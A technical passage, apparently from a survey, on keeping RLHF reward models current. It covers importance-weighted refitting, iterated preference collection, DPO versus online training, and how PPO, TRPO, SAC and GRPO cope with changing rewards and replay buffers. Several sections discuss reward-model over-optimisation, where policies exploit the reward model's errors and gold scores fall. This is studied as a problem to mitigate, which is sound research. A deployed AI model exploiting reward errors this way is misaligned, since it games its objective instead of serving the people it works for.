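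The starting policy writes one-paragraph answers 50% of the time, two-paragraph answers 45% and three-paragraph answers 5%. By the time of the refit, training has reversed these proportions to 5%, 45% and 50%. The table shows how often each pair of different lengths occurs among the old comparisons and among pairs from the current policy. The remaining pairs compare answers of equal length, so they provide no information about which length is preferred.

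| Lengths compared | Raters prefer the longer | Share of old pairs | Share of current pairs | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 paragraphs | 75% | 45% | 4.5% | 0.1 |
| 2 and 3 paragraphs | 25% | 4.5% | 45% | 10 |
| 1 and 3 paragraphs | 50% | 5% | 5% | 1 |

The reward model fitted to the old pairs adds about 0.62 points per paragraph, so it rewards answers that are too long. When it is fitted to the current pairs, it subtracts 0.62 points per paragraph and pushes the policy back toward shorter answers. The second fit is right about the choices the policy now faces most often, though neither is right for every length.

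Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, obtain the second fit without new labels. They multiply the loss on each old pair by an importance weight. If π₀ is the policy that generated the comparisons, the loss becomes

Loss_t(r) = −E ρ_t · log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

with ρ_t = π_t(y_w | x) π_t(y_l | x) / (π₀(y_w | x) π₀(y_l | x)).

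Here E averages over pairs from π₀. The probability that a rater prefers one response to another doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so it cancels out of ρ_t. In the example, the weights multiply the influence of two-versus-three comparisons by ten and divide that of one-versus-two comparisons by ten.

With unlimited data, the weighted fit converges to the best available reward model for the current policy, while the ordinary fit converges to the best one for π₀. After the first policy update, these two models generally differ unless the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly. Collecting more comparisons from π₀ therefore doesn't fix the ordinary fit.

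The weights make the estimate noisier. In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons from the example, 545 would compare different lengths. After weighting, they contain about as much information as 65 equally weighted ones, by the standard formula of the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted fit's loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the best possible by at most

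4W · R_N + W · C · √((2/N) log(2/δ)),

where W is the largest weight, N the number of comparisons, C the largest loss on one pair, and R_N a measure of the reward model's flexibility. If W doubles, the second term stays the same only with four times as many comparisons.

For language models, W can be very large. If every token in two 50-token responses has become 10% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. The ratio is always defined, because a language model gives every possible response some probability, but weighting can't make up for missing comparisons. If nobody compared any three-paragraph answers, the weighted data won't show that raters dislike them.

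### Importance weighting in practice

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the method on a two-dimensional problem, using a reward model with only four hidden units. Three rounds of fitting and training with the full weights brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary training stalled.

The team had to use much weaker weights for its language models. It capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001, so the largest possible weight was about 1.002. A pair that had become a trillion times less likely would still have a weight of 0.97. The refits were therefore close to ordinary refits on the old data.

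Even so, the method did well. The team trained Pythia-1B, a small open language model, to summarise Reddit posts, using labels from an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They refitted the reward model after every 100,000 rollouts. At each refit, they made the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty and reset the network that PPO uses to predict rewards. The table separates the effects of these changes. Win rates show how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's reference summary.

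| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the prediction network reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with a new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, one refit | 68.6% |
| Full method, two refits | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference alone gives about two-thirds of the improvement. Refitting adds roughly four more points, but each row comes from a single run, and PPO's results in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three runs.

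It is also unclear whether the weights contributed to those four points. Neither partial version of the method refitted the reward model with equal weights, and increasing the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 had no consistent effect. A new reward model may help simply because its errors differ from the old one's, so it would stop rewarding some of the mistakes the policy had learned to exploit. The theoretical argument for weighting is sound, but the language-model results are better evidence for refitting and moving the KL reference than for weighting.

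### Collecting new comparisons

The most direct remedy is to ask raters to compare the policy's latest outputs. Experiments by Swamy and colleagues give fairly clean evidence that this helps. On simulated control tasks, they stopped updating the reward model partway through training and left the rest of the method unchanged. The policy could still generate new rollouts, and the true preferences stayed the same, but it consistently performed worse than in runs where the reward model kept being updated.

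Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated rounds in more detail. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, fitted a new reward model, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 million, and the gold model that supplied the labels 7 billion.

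In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. When the policy restarted from the supervised model each round, the score stayed positive even at such divergences by the fourth round. The KL penalty was only 0.0001, which made this a severe test. In the summarisation experiment of Xu and colleagues, policies with an ordinary penalty ended at a divergence of about 10.

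Most methods improved little after the third round. In every round, the reward model's scores diverged again from the gold model's as the policy moved away from the newest comparisons.

The reward model did best when it trained on all the comparisons collected so far. This was partly because it had more data, since by the fourth round it had four times as many comparisons as a model trained on the latest round alone. But when Wolf and colleagues trained a model on a sample of the same total size as the latest round, drawn from all the rounds, it still did slightly better than the model trained only on the latest comparisons.

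One likely reason is that each new policy started again from the supervised model. During training, it produced the kinds of outputs that earlier comparisons covered, so the reward model had to be accurate on those as well as on outputs from near the end of training. Gauthier and colleagues got a similar result in their small-network experiments, where keeping all past rollouts prevented the policy from drifting far from its target.

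Restarting from the supervised model gave the most reliable results, although it discarded the previous round's policy training. Policies that continued from the last round often couldn't recover once they had over-optimised. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite newer reward models. Starting from a mixture of the old and new parameters worked better, but the worst runs still didn't recover. A better reward model can correct the direction of training but still not quickly undo what the policy has already learned.

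### Offline and online preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no reward model to refit, but the comparisons it trains on can be just as old. The offline loss depends only on the responses in those comparisons, not on anything else the model might write.

Swamy and colleagues give an example in which a model completes the sentence "The ___ orbits around the ___". The only comparison in the data is between "Moon, Earth", which raters prefer, and "Moon, Sun". Suppose two models begin with "Moon" 99% of the time and "Earth" 1% of the time. After "Moon", both always continue with "Earth". After "Earth", one model writes "Earth" and the other writes "Sun". Both assign the same probabilities to the two compared sentences, so an offline loss is the same for both. Sampling new responses would eventually reveal that one model sometimes writes that the Earth orbits around the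 Earth.

This argument favours online training, but new rollouts help only if the model that scores them is accurate. Ackermann and colleagues compare offline DPO with reinforcement learning that uses new rollouts and a frozen reward model, both starting from the same comparisons. The last column adds two weighted refits and the changes that accompany them. Qwen is a family of open models from Alibaba.

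| Task and model | DPO, offline | New rollouts, frozen reward model | New rollouts, refitted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chats, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chats, Qwen 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

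Training on new rollouts beat offline DPO in three of six cases when the reward model was frozen, and in every case when it was refit. Most results come from single runs, and the researchers did little tuning on the larger models, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact gaps. In a separate test with smaller datasets, offline methods did better with few comparisons and online methods did better with many.

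The team also tested weighted preference optimisation, a version of DPO that is meant to imitate online training by giving more weight to responses the current policy is likely to produce. It multiplies the loss by π_t(y_w | x) π_t(y_l | x) without dividing by the probabilities under π₀. This is a correct importance weight only if π₀ gives all responses equal probability, which a language model doesn't do. Weighted preference optimisation beat ordinary DPO in three of the six cases.

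Iterated DPO reduces the problem by labelling new responses between rounds. Each round starts with current data, which becomes stale as the policy trains, so the more updates each round has, the further the method is from fully online training.

### Why refitting can resemble self-play

Frequent refitting may also help when preferences are cyclic. No fixed reward can represent such preferences, but a reward that changes as the policy changes can lead the policy towards the minimax winner, as in SPO.

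To see the connection, suppose the reward model can give each response any score, and it trains on many comparisons between pairs of the current policy's rollouts. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one:

E σ(r(y) − r(y')) = (1 + P(y, π_t))/2,  with y' sampled from π_t.

The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. The fitted reward therefore ranks responses exactly as SPO's reward P(y, π_t) does. When the scores are close together, σ(z) is approximately 1/2 + z/4, which gives

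r(y) ≈ 2P(y, π_t) + constant.

In the earlier example with responses a, b and c, the reward fitted to a uniform policy was about (−0.42, 0.42, 0), and twice SPO's reward is (−0.4, 0.4, 0). A small policy update followed by an immediate refit is therefore almost the same as a step of self-play with twice the learning rate.

The resemblance depends on refitting the reward model before the policy has moved far. If the policy in the example trained fully on the first reward with β = 0.1, it would produce b 98.5% of the time and a about once in 4,000 samples. Only about one new comparison in 2,300 would be between a and b, so the refitted model might easily fail to reflect that raters prefer a, and the policy could stay at b indefinitely.

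Old comparisons also weaken the resemblance. If the pairs come from earlier policies, the fitted reward roughly measures how well a response does against those stale opponents. Pooling all past comparisons can then cause the same problem as never discarding rollouts from a queue, because the oldest opponents influence every refit. Pooling worked well for Wolf and colleagues, but their gold model's preferences were fixed and had no cycles.

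### How often to refit

In their test with three options and cyclic preferences, Swamy and colleagues chose to update the reward model once every 16 policy updates. When they updated it less often and also used a smaller bonus for randomness, the policy settled too early on an arbitrary option. This fits the explanation above, since a policy that always gives one response generates no informative comparisons, and a bonus for randomness keeps the other options in the data. But they reported the two changes together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of updating the reward model less often.

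More frequent updates made training unstable. One plausible cause is noise, because each reward-model update used only 64 comparisons. Another is that PPO's predictions of future reward become inaccurate whenever the reward changes. Even at the chosen frequency, the policy typically ended up at a single option far from the minimax winner. This experiment provides no evidence that a refitted reward model approximates self-play in practice, though the approximation may hold in theory.

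Ackermann and colleagues also found that refitting less often could raise the final gold score. Refitting every 100,000 rollouts gave a higher score than refitting every 50,000 or 25,000, and refitting every 10,000 did much worse. They suggest this is because PPO's prediction network starts again from scratch after each refit. Its errors remained large for about the first 20,000 rollouts, so with a refit every 10,000 it would never become accurate. More frequent refits might work better with a method that didn't reset this network or didn't need one. They also gave better results early in training, so they could still suit a short run.

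A reasonable schedule for retraining the reward model depends on how far the policy has moved, whether there are enough new labels for a reliable fit, and how long the policy's optimiser takes to adjust to a new reward. Retraining after a fixed number of policy updates is only a rough substitute for tracking these factors.

### Choosing a remedy

The methods for dealing with old comparisons differ mainly in what they require.

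| Remedy | Extra cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons only | new labels every round | each round has enough labels, and the policy won't return to older outputs |
| Old and new comparisons together | new labels, and longer fitting each round | raters' preferences are stable and not strongly cyclic |
| Importance-weighted fitting | no new labels | old data include outputs like the current ones, and their original probabilities are available |
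| AI raters | computation instead of human time | the AI agrees with people about the new outputs |
| Ensembles of reward models | several models to train and sometimes to run | the models make different errors |

When human labels are affordable, combining old and new comparisons is the best-supported approach. However, fitting takes more computation as the dataset grows, and new comparisons become a smaller share of the data. In PbPO, for example, Jia adds 32 comparisons per episode, so by episode 300 the newest make up only about 0.3% of the total. PbPO partly compensates by choosing pairs that differ in ways not covered by earlier comparisons.

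Importance weighting adds little computing time by comparison. With two refits, the method of Ackermann and colleagues took 653 minutes instead of 549, an increase of 19%, because generating rollouts takes far longer than fitting a reward model. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that also needs no new preference labels. It adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO, and the paper reports faster training and better results on a separate test set. Like weighting, this method can work only if the old labels contain information that still applies to the new responses.

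AI raters can label new responses quickly, but their mistakes become part of the reward. One method samples ten responses to each prompt, groups them by meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as better than one from another group. This assumes the most common answer is the best. When Ackermann and colleagues implemented this method themselves, it did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four tests. A stronger judge should do better, but even GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model the team used in another experiment, slightly favoured whichever summary came first.

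Ensembles help when their members' errors are independent. Averaging four such models would halve the typical error, so in the example with ten unfamiliar responses, the highest score would overstate the value by about 0.8 points instead of 1.5. Models trained on the same old comparisons are likely to share many errors, which averaging can't remove. Wolf and colleagues found that when the models had 70 million parameters, averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, ensembles did nearly as well as combining all the data.

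### Published refresh schedules

AI laboratories have published few details about how often they collect new comparisons. Christiano and colleagues refitted their reward model continuously in 2017, while the InstructGPT team kept theirs fixed during PPO in 2022. That year, Anthropic researchers also described updating their preference models and policies roughly weekly with new human feedback. According to Wolf and colleagues, these rounds were meant to fix weaknesses that the Anthropic team attributed to a lack of data on high-scoring responses. The team restarted the policy from the supervised model in each round. Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, went through several rounds of selecting high-scoring responses, supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

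These schedules are hard to compare, because the time between refits doesn't determine how stale the comparisons become. A policy might change greatly during a day of training and then stay the same for the rest of the week while raters compare its outputs.

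## PPO, TRPO and SAC as the policy optimiser in these games

The theory of self-play assumes that each update multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η r_t(y)) and then rescales. Nobody can do this exactly with a large neural network, because changing its parameters to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. Practical systems therefore approximate the update with a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. TRPO, PPO and SAC do this in different ways, and they keep old rollouts for very different lengths of time, which matters when the reward changes during training.

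### From exponential weights to a gradient step

A state s is the situation in which the policy chooses an action a. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a and then following the policy. The value V(s) is the average Q-value of the policy's own actions, and the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than that average. With many steps, the exponential-weights update becomes

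π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s) · exp(η A_t(s, a)).

Unlike exponential weights, an ordinary policy gradient scales the update for each response by that response's probability. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number θ_y for each response y and gives y with probability π(y) proportional to exp(θ_y). Exponential weights adds ηA(y) to θ_y. A gradient step on the average reward, with the same step size η, adds ηπ(y)A(y), so if the policy gives y 1% of the time, θ_y changes by a hundredth as much.

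Kakade's natural policy gradient (2001) corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix F, which holds the second derivatives of the KL divergence between the old and new policies. For this simple policy, multiplying F by the list of advantages gives the ordinary gradient, whose entry for each response is π(y) · A(y). Multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹ therefore recovers the advantages (up to a constant that affects no probability), so a step of size η is exactly an exponential-weights update.

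Swamy and colleagues rely on this equivalence, which they note holds only for some policy parameterisations, when they replace exponential weights with deep reinforcement learning. In a large network, responses share parameters, so the natural gradient finds the parameter change that best fits the advantages by least squares, weighting each response by its probability. The fit can be poor for rare responses, which is a problem in a cyclic game, where the best reply to the current policy may be a response that the policy has almost stopped producing.

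### TRPO moves a fixed distance

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, choose each new policy by solving

maximise over θ:  E [π_θ(a | s)/π_old(a | s) · A_old(s, a)]
subject to:  E KL(π_old(· | s) ‖ π_θ(· | s)) ≤ δ.

Both averages use states and actions sampled from the old policy, and the fraction is the importance ratio. TRPO uses a linear approximation of the objective and a quadratic approximation of the constraint, which together give a step in the direction of the natural gradient. It then adjusts the step length with a line search.

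TRPO is based on a proof that a new policy's true performance is at least the surrogate objective minus C times the largest KL divergence from the old policy in any state. Here C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest possible advantage and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is about 40,000, and a penalty that large would permit only tiny steps. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a constraint, and used the average divergence instead of the largest. Their theory also ignores errors in the estimated advantages. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that a step whose average KL divergence is limited to δ can make the policy worse by only a bounded amount, which depends on δ.

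These guarantees assume a fixed reward. In self-play, an improvement means the new policy beats the previous one. In rock-paper-scissors, each new policy can beat the last indefinitely without getting closer to equilibrium.

The constraint causes another problem in games. For a single choice, the solution to TRPO's approximate problem is an exponential-weights update with

η = √(2δ)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards under the current policy. Near a minimax winner that mixes all the responses, every response earns almost the same, so σ is small and the learning rate becomes large. Suppose a policy plays rock 34% of the time and the other hands 33% each. Its best rival has a margin of only 0.01. One TRPO step with δ = 0.01, the value in the original robot experiments, changes the policy to about 34% rock, 39% paper and 27% scissors, and the best rival's margin grows to 0.06.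 With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, no probability would change by more than 0.04 percentage points. TRPO can settle closer to a mixed equilibrium only if δ shrinks during training.

### PPO clips the importance ratio

TRPO is fairly complicated to implement. It is also incompatible with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training, and with sharing parameters between the policy and a value network. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted similar reliability from ordinary gradient steps. If ρ is the importance ratio of an action, PPO maximises the average of

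min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip moves ρ to the nearest end of the range if it falls outside. (This ε is a chosen setting, typically 0.2.)

Suppose the old policy took an action 10% of the time. If the action's advantage is positive, raising its probability improves the objective until the probability reaches 12%, after which the action contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the gradient stops once the probability falls to 8%. But if updates on other data push the probability of a positive-advantage action down to 5%, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability up.

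PPO's clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability ratio past the limit, but an update for one action can still push another's ratio past it because the actions share parameters. Most language-model systems also apply the limit to each token separately. If every token of a 100-token response becomes 5% more likely, every ratio is well within the limit, but the whole response becomes about 130 times as likely.

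At the start of each batch, every ratio is 1 and PPO follows the ordinary policy gradient, without the natural gradient's correction for rare responses. It resembles exponential weights mainly because it takes small steps. If the optimiser fully maximised the clipped objective for a single choice, every response with a positive advantage would end with a ratio of at least 1.2, and every response with a negative advantage with a ratio of at most 0.8, regardless of the sizes of the advantages. PPO stops long before that point, but its steps don't necessarily shrink in proportion to the rewards near an equilibrium.

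For simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues collected batches of 2,048 steps and trained on each batch ten times in minibatches of 64. With one robot running at a time, that is 320 updates per batch, so the last minibatch has a policy lag of 319, compared with seven for InstructGPT. PPO's clipping makes this amount of reuse workable. On seven tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, mostly because one robot's policy became far worse than random.

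### SAC learns values from a replay buffer

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, add a bonus for randomness to the reward. The policy maximises the sum over time steps of

E [r(s, a) + α H(π(· | s))],

where the entropy H is the average of −log π(a | s), and the temperature α sets its weight. SAC trains networks to satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E V(s'),  with V(s') = E [Q(s', a') − α log π(a' | s')],

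in which s' is the next state and the current policy chooses a'. It then moves the policy towards

π_new(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α).

SAC trains on records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, drawn at random from a replay buffer. It needs no importance ratios, because the equation for Q holds whichever policy chose the action a, and SAC samples the next action a' from the current policy. Policy lag does less direct harm than in PPO, although a buffer full of old data may contain few of the states the current policy visits.

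Haarnoja and colleagues call the exact version of this procedure soft policy iteration. They prove that it converges when the reward is fixed and there are finitely many actions, but they can carry it out exactly only when a table can list every state and action. Swamy and colleagues use the same name for the exponential-weights update, whose target, unlike SAC's, contains the old policy's probabilities. In a single-choice game, SAC's target is a softened best response to only the latest opponent, whereas the exponential-weights target is a softened best response to all the opponents so far.

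In rock-paper-scissors, moving the policy all the way to SAC's target in one update multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium by about 0.58/α. With α = 0.1, the deviation would grow nearly sixfold. Exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.1 takes 417 updates to double it.

SAC avoids such jumps because its policy network takes many small gradient steps. If those were natural-gradient steps of size η, the update would be

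π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s)^(1−ηα) · exp(η Q(s, a)).

This has the same form as the update in Nash-MD and INPO, with a uniform reference policy and α in place of β. Small steps with a large enough entropy bonus could therefore damp the cycling, as the KL penalty does. But SAC's actual steps are ordinary gradient steps on a shared network, so this argument doesn't guarantee convergence.

### When the reward changes

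TRPO and PPO handle a changing reward mainly by discarding data. After the reward model is refitted, it scores the next batch of rollouts, and the old batch is gone within minutes. TRPO and PPO therefore need many more rollouts than SAC. PPO used each robot step ten times, while SAC in SPO's experiments made one update on 256 stored steps for every new step, so it drew each step about 256 times.

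Reusing old data has had mixed results even when the reward never changes. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with ACER, an algorithm that keeps a replay buffer, on 49 Atari games. PPO had the highest average score over all of training in 30 games, and ACER in 18. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19.

Reusing old data is riskier when the reward changes. In the earlier example, the policy plays rock 60% of the time and later plays scissors 60% of the time, with the other hands at 20% each. If half of a buffer comes from each period and every hand keeps the reward it earned at the time, a Q-network trained on the buffer learns the averages in the first column.

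| Hand | Average stored reward | Reward against an equal mixture of both policies | Reward against the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Paper | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Scissors | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

Paper is the worst choice against the current policy, but the stored rewards rank it above scissors. The stored rewards don't reproduce fictitious play either, which also uses old opponents. Most of the rock plays in the buffer come from the period when rock earned nothing, so rock's average stored reward is half of what it would earn against the mixture of old opponents. A replay buffer therefore gives old opponents the wrong weights unless something corrects for how often the policy played each hand.

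Old rewards can be misleading even without a cycle. For example, suppose a robot steadily learns to run faster, and the preference function always favours the faster run. An early run that beat 90 of its 100 opponents has a stored reward of 0.8. A much faster run, made later, beats only half of its own opponents and gets 0. The Q-network learns from these rewards that the slow run was better, because the two runs were scored against different opponents. If both had faced the same opponents, however old, their rewards would have been in the right order.

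The value networks are also slow to adjust. SAC's target for Q(s, a) includes the estimated value of the next state, which was learned from earlier rewards. Even with every stored reward corrected, a full round of updates with γ = 0.99 may remove only 1% of the remaining error, so halving it can take 69 rounds. PPO's value network has a similar problem after a refit, which is why Ackermann and colleagues reset it. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no value network.

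### Relabelling the buffer

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, made SAC usable with a changing reward model by recomputing the rewards. Their method repeats this cycle:

1. Show a teacher pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour and record which clip the teacher prefers.
2. Train the reward model on all the preferences collected so far.
3. Replace every reward in the replay buffer with the new model's score.
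4. Run SAC for a fixed number of iterations, adding new steps to the buffer, before asking the teacher again.

The reward function stays fixed between feedback sessions, so all the stored rewards are consistent. Relabelling a buffer of a million steps takes a million evaluations of a small network and no human time.

The buffer can include behaviour collected before the teacher has given any preferences. PEBBLE starts by training the agent to visit varied states, using the logarithm of the distance from each state to its k-th nearest neighbour as a temporary reward. This gives the teacher more informative clips than random movements would. After the first feedback session, relabelling replaces the temporary rewards, so SAC can learn the task from the exploratory data.

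Lee and colleagues report that PEBBLE outperformed earlier preference-based methods on walking and object-handling tasks. That result reflects the combined effect of relabelling, off-policy learning and the exploration phase. Swamy and colleagues compare recomputed rewards with stored ones, which gives more direct evidence that relabelling helps.

Relabelling is harder in the preference game because the new reward for a stored rollout is its win rate against current opponents, which requires new comparisons. Relabelling a full buffer of 1,000 rollouts against a queue of ten opponents takes 10,000 comparisons. At ten seconds each, that is about 28 hours of human work, and the policy will have changed again before they are done. A learned preference model can make the comparisons quickly, provided it is accurate on both the old and the new rollouts.

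### SPO's buffer settings

Swamy and colleagues used SAC for their simulated robots and chose two combinations of queue and buffer. For cyclic preferences and for the task with a limit on the final quarter's reward, the queue held ten rollouts and the buffer held 1 million steps. For preferences based on a true reward, with or without random errors, they lengthened the queue to 100 because single comparisons were noisier. They also cut the buffer to 100,000 steps so that the preference information wouldn't become too stale. (For the Ant robot, their appendix gives a queue of 10 in one place and 100 in another.)

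The number of rollouts in each buffer follows from the other reported figures. The reward-model baseline made 2.5 million comparisons in batches of 64, with one batch for every 256 policy updates, which implies 10 million updates. At one update per step, that is 10 million steps. If SPO ran for equally long, each of its 10,000 episodes lasted 1,000 steps. The smaller buffer would then hold 100 rollouts, the same number as the queue, and the larger one would hold 1,000.

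A stored reward has two sources of age. The rollout has been in the buffer for some time, and its opponents were already in the queue when the rollout arrived. The table adds the average ages from the two sources.

| Buffer | Queue | Rollouts in buffer | Average age of the opponents behind a stored reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million steps | 10 | 1,000 | 505 episodes |
| 1 million steps (hypothetical) | 100 | 1,000 | 550 episodes |
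| 100,000 steps | 100 | 100 | 100 episodes |

The buffer is the main source of staleness. Shortening it reduced the average age by more than 80%, while lengthening the queue alone would have raised the average age by only 9%. Swamy and colleagues give no results for other buffer sizes on these tasks, so it isn't clear how much the change helped. But it makes sense for robots that steadily improve, because their old and new win rates aren't comparable.

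It is more surprising that the larger buffer worked with cyclic preferences, where stale opponents push the latest policy furthest from equilibrium. One likely reason is that the Ant robot only had to match the minimax winner on average over training, and delay affects that average much less than it affects the final policy. The learning rate was also small, and 505 episodes is only about 5% of a 10,000-episode run.

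When the buffer and the queue have the same length, SPO could relabel stored rollouts without any new comparisons. It already compares each new rollout with every rollout in the queue, and each comparison gives a result for both. Once training is under way, the results for every pair among the latest 100 rollouts are therefore known. Keeping them in a table would give each stored rollout's current win rate and halve the average age of its opponents, from 100 episodes to 50. The published algorithm scores each rollout only once, when it arrives. With 1,000 rollouts in the buffer and ten in the queue, relabelling this way would need almost 1,000 comparisons per new episode instead of ten.

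Switching to PPO doesn't remove stale opponents. In the three-option test, SPO used PPO with a queue of 1,000 earlier choices. PPO discarded its training batches quickly, but the rewards in those batches still depended on opponents that were 500 choices old on average.

### The algorithms compared

The table describes typical versions of each algorithm. Any of them can also have stale opponents if a queue supplies the rewards.

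| Algorithm | Data reuse | Main kind of staleness | Correction | Memory | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | one policy update per batch | very little | limit on KL divergence | policy and one batch | simulated robots, imitation learning |
| PPO | about 1 to 15 passes over each batch | short policy lag, outdated value network | clipped importance ratio | policy, value network and one batch | language models, games, robots |
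| GRPO | one or a few passes over each batch | short policy lag | clipped importance ratio | policy and one batch | language models |
| SAC | hundreds of uses of each step | stale rewards and the Q-values learned from them | none for the rewards | policy, value networks and a large buffer | robots with a fixed reward |
| SAC with relabelling | hundreds of uses of each step | outdated Q-values after each refit | new scores for the whole buffer | as for SAC, plus the reward model | robots learning from preferences |

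### Why language models use PPO and GRPO

SAC's main advantage is that it needs fewer new rollouts, which is valuable for a physical robot because it can't run faster than real time. SAC's Q-network also combines information from different attempts that pass through similar states. Language models benefit less from this because two long responses rarely share the same text beyond the first few words, and the reward usually arrives only at the end.

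Memory is another obstacle to using SAC. The original SAC trains a policy, two Q-networks and a value network, and keeps a slowly changing copy of the value network. If each of these five networks were a 7-billion-parameter language model, they would have 35 billion parameters in total. PPO needs only the policy and a value network, in addition to the reward and reference models that RLHF already uses.

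GRPO removes the value network too. For each group of responses sampled from the old policy, it maximises the average of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β(u_i − log u_i − 1),

where A_i is the normalised reward of response i and u_i = π_ref/π_θ for that response. The first part is PPO's clipped objective, with the group's average in place of a learned value. TRPO had a similar option in 2015, called vine sampling, which returned the simulator to one state and tried several actions from it. A physical robot can't return to an exact earlier state, but a language model can answer the same prompt as often as necessary.

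GRPO departs from the game theory in two ways. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation has much the same effect as TRPO's fixed step: when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, it magnifies small differences, many of which may be noise. The penalty also has an unusual gradient. Vojnovic and Yun show that where training settles, it acts like KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of the usual KL(π ‖ π_ref). Ignoring clipping, the final policy satisfies

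π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − (A(y) − Ā)/β),

where A(y) is the expected advantage of y and Ā is the policy's average. This replaces the exponential in the usual formula. Suppose noisy rewards favour one of two responses 70% of the time, the reference policy gives each equally often, and β = 0.1. The regularised preference game would give the better response 98% of the time. GRPO with groups of two would settle at 89%.

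In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested SAC's entropy bonus on language models, separately from its replay buffer. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, and used the same training algorithm to compare the standard KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They divided the bonus by the response's length so that longer answers wouldn't automatically receive a larger one.

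At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the KL penalty kept training stable, but the entropy bonus failed to prevent over-optimisation in any of the models, whatever its weight. Reducing the rate to 10⁻⁷ helped the 1-billion-parameter model, but that model did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model ended up worse than its supervised starting point even at half that rate. Tightening PPO's clipping range to 0.0001 didn't prevent this, so small steps alone were not enough. When Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the bonus to penalise randomness, the smallest model became stable at 10⁻⁶, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed.

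Rearranging the KL penalty explains the difference between the two objectives:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) + β E log π_ref(y | x).

The standard penalty already contains an entropy bonus, along with a second term that lowers the reward for text that is unlikely under the reference model. Without that second term, the bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over all strings of tokens, nearly all of which are nonsense.

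These results are strong evidence that language models need a reference policy, though each came from a single training run and GPT-4o mini judged the summaries. They provide little evidence about replay, because the experiments used no buffer and no Q-network. A version of SAC could still include the reference policy by adding β log π_ref to the reward, and this term would not need relabelling because it never changes.

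In the preference game, PPO and GRPO have the advantage that a batch needs no relabelling if they use it up within a few updates. The language-model version of SPO compares fresh responses with one another, so the rewards and opponents are both current when training starts on the batch. Asynchronous systems, which generate new rollouts while training on earlier ones, are faster but lose part of this advantage.

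## Asynchronous training and old rollouts in language models

Engineers accept the policy lag of asynchronous training to avoid waiting for slow responses. Language models generate one token at a time, and some responses take far longer than others. A synchronous system must wait for the slowest response in each batch before starting the next batch.

*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an asynchronous system for reasoning models, whose answers can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Slides for the paper give the example of a batch in which most responses take ten minutes and one takes two hours, so a machine that finished in ten minutes would sit idle for 92% of the time. Agents that use tools are slower still. Even a small batch of coding tasks can take more than 100 minutes, according to *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026).

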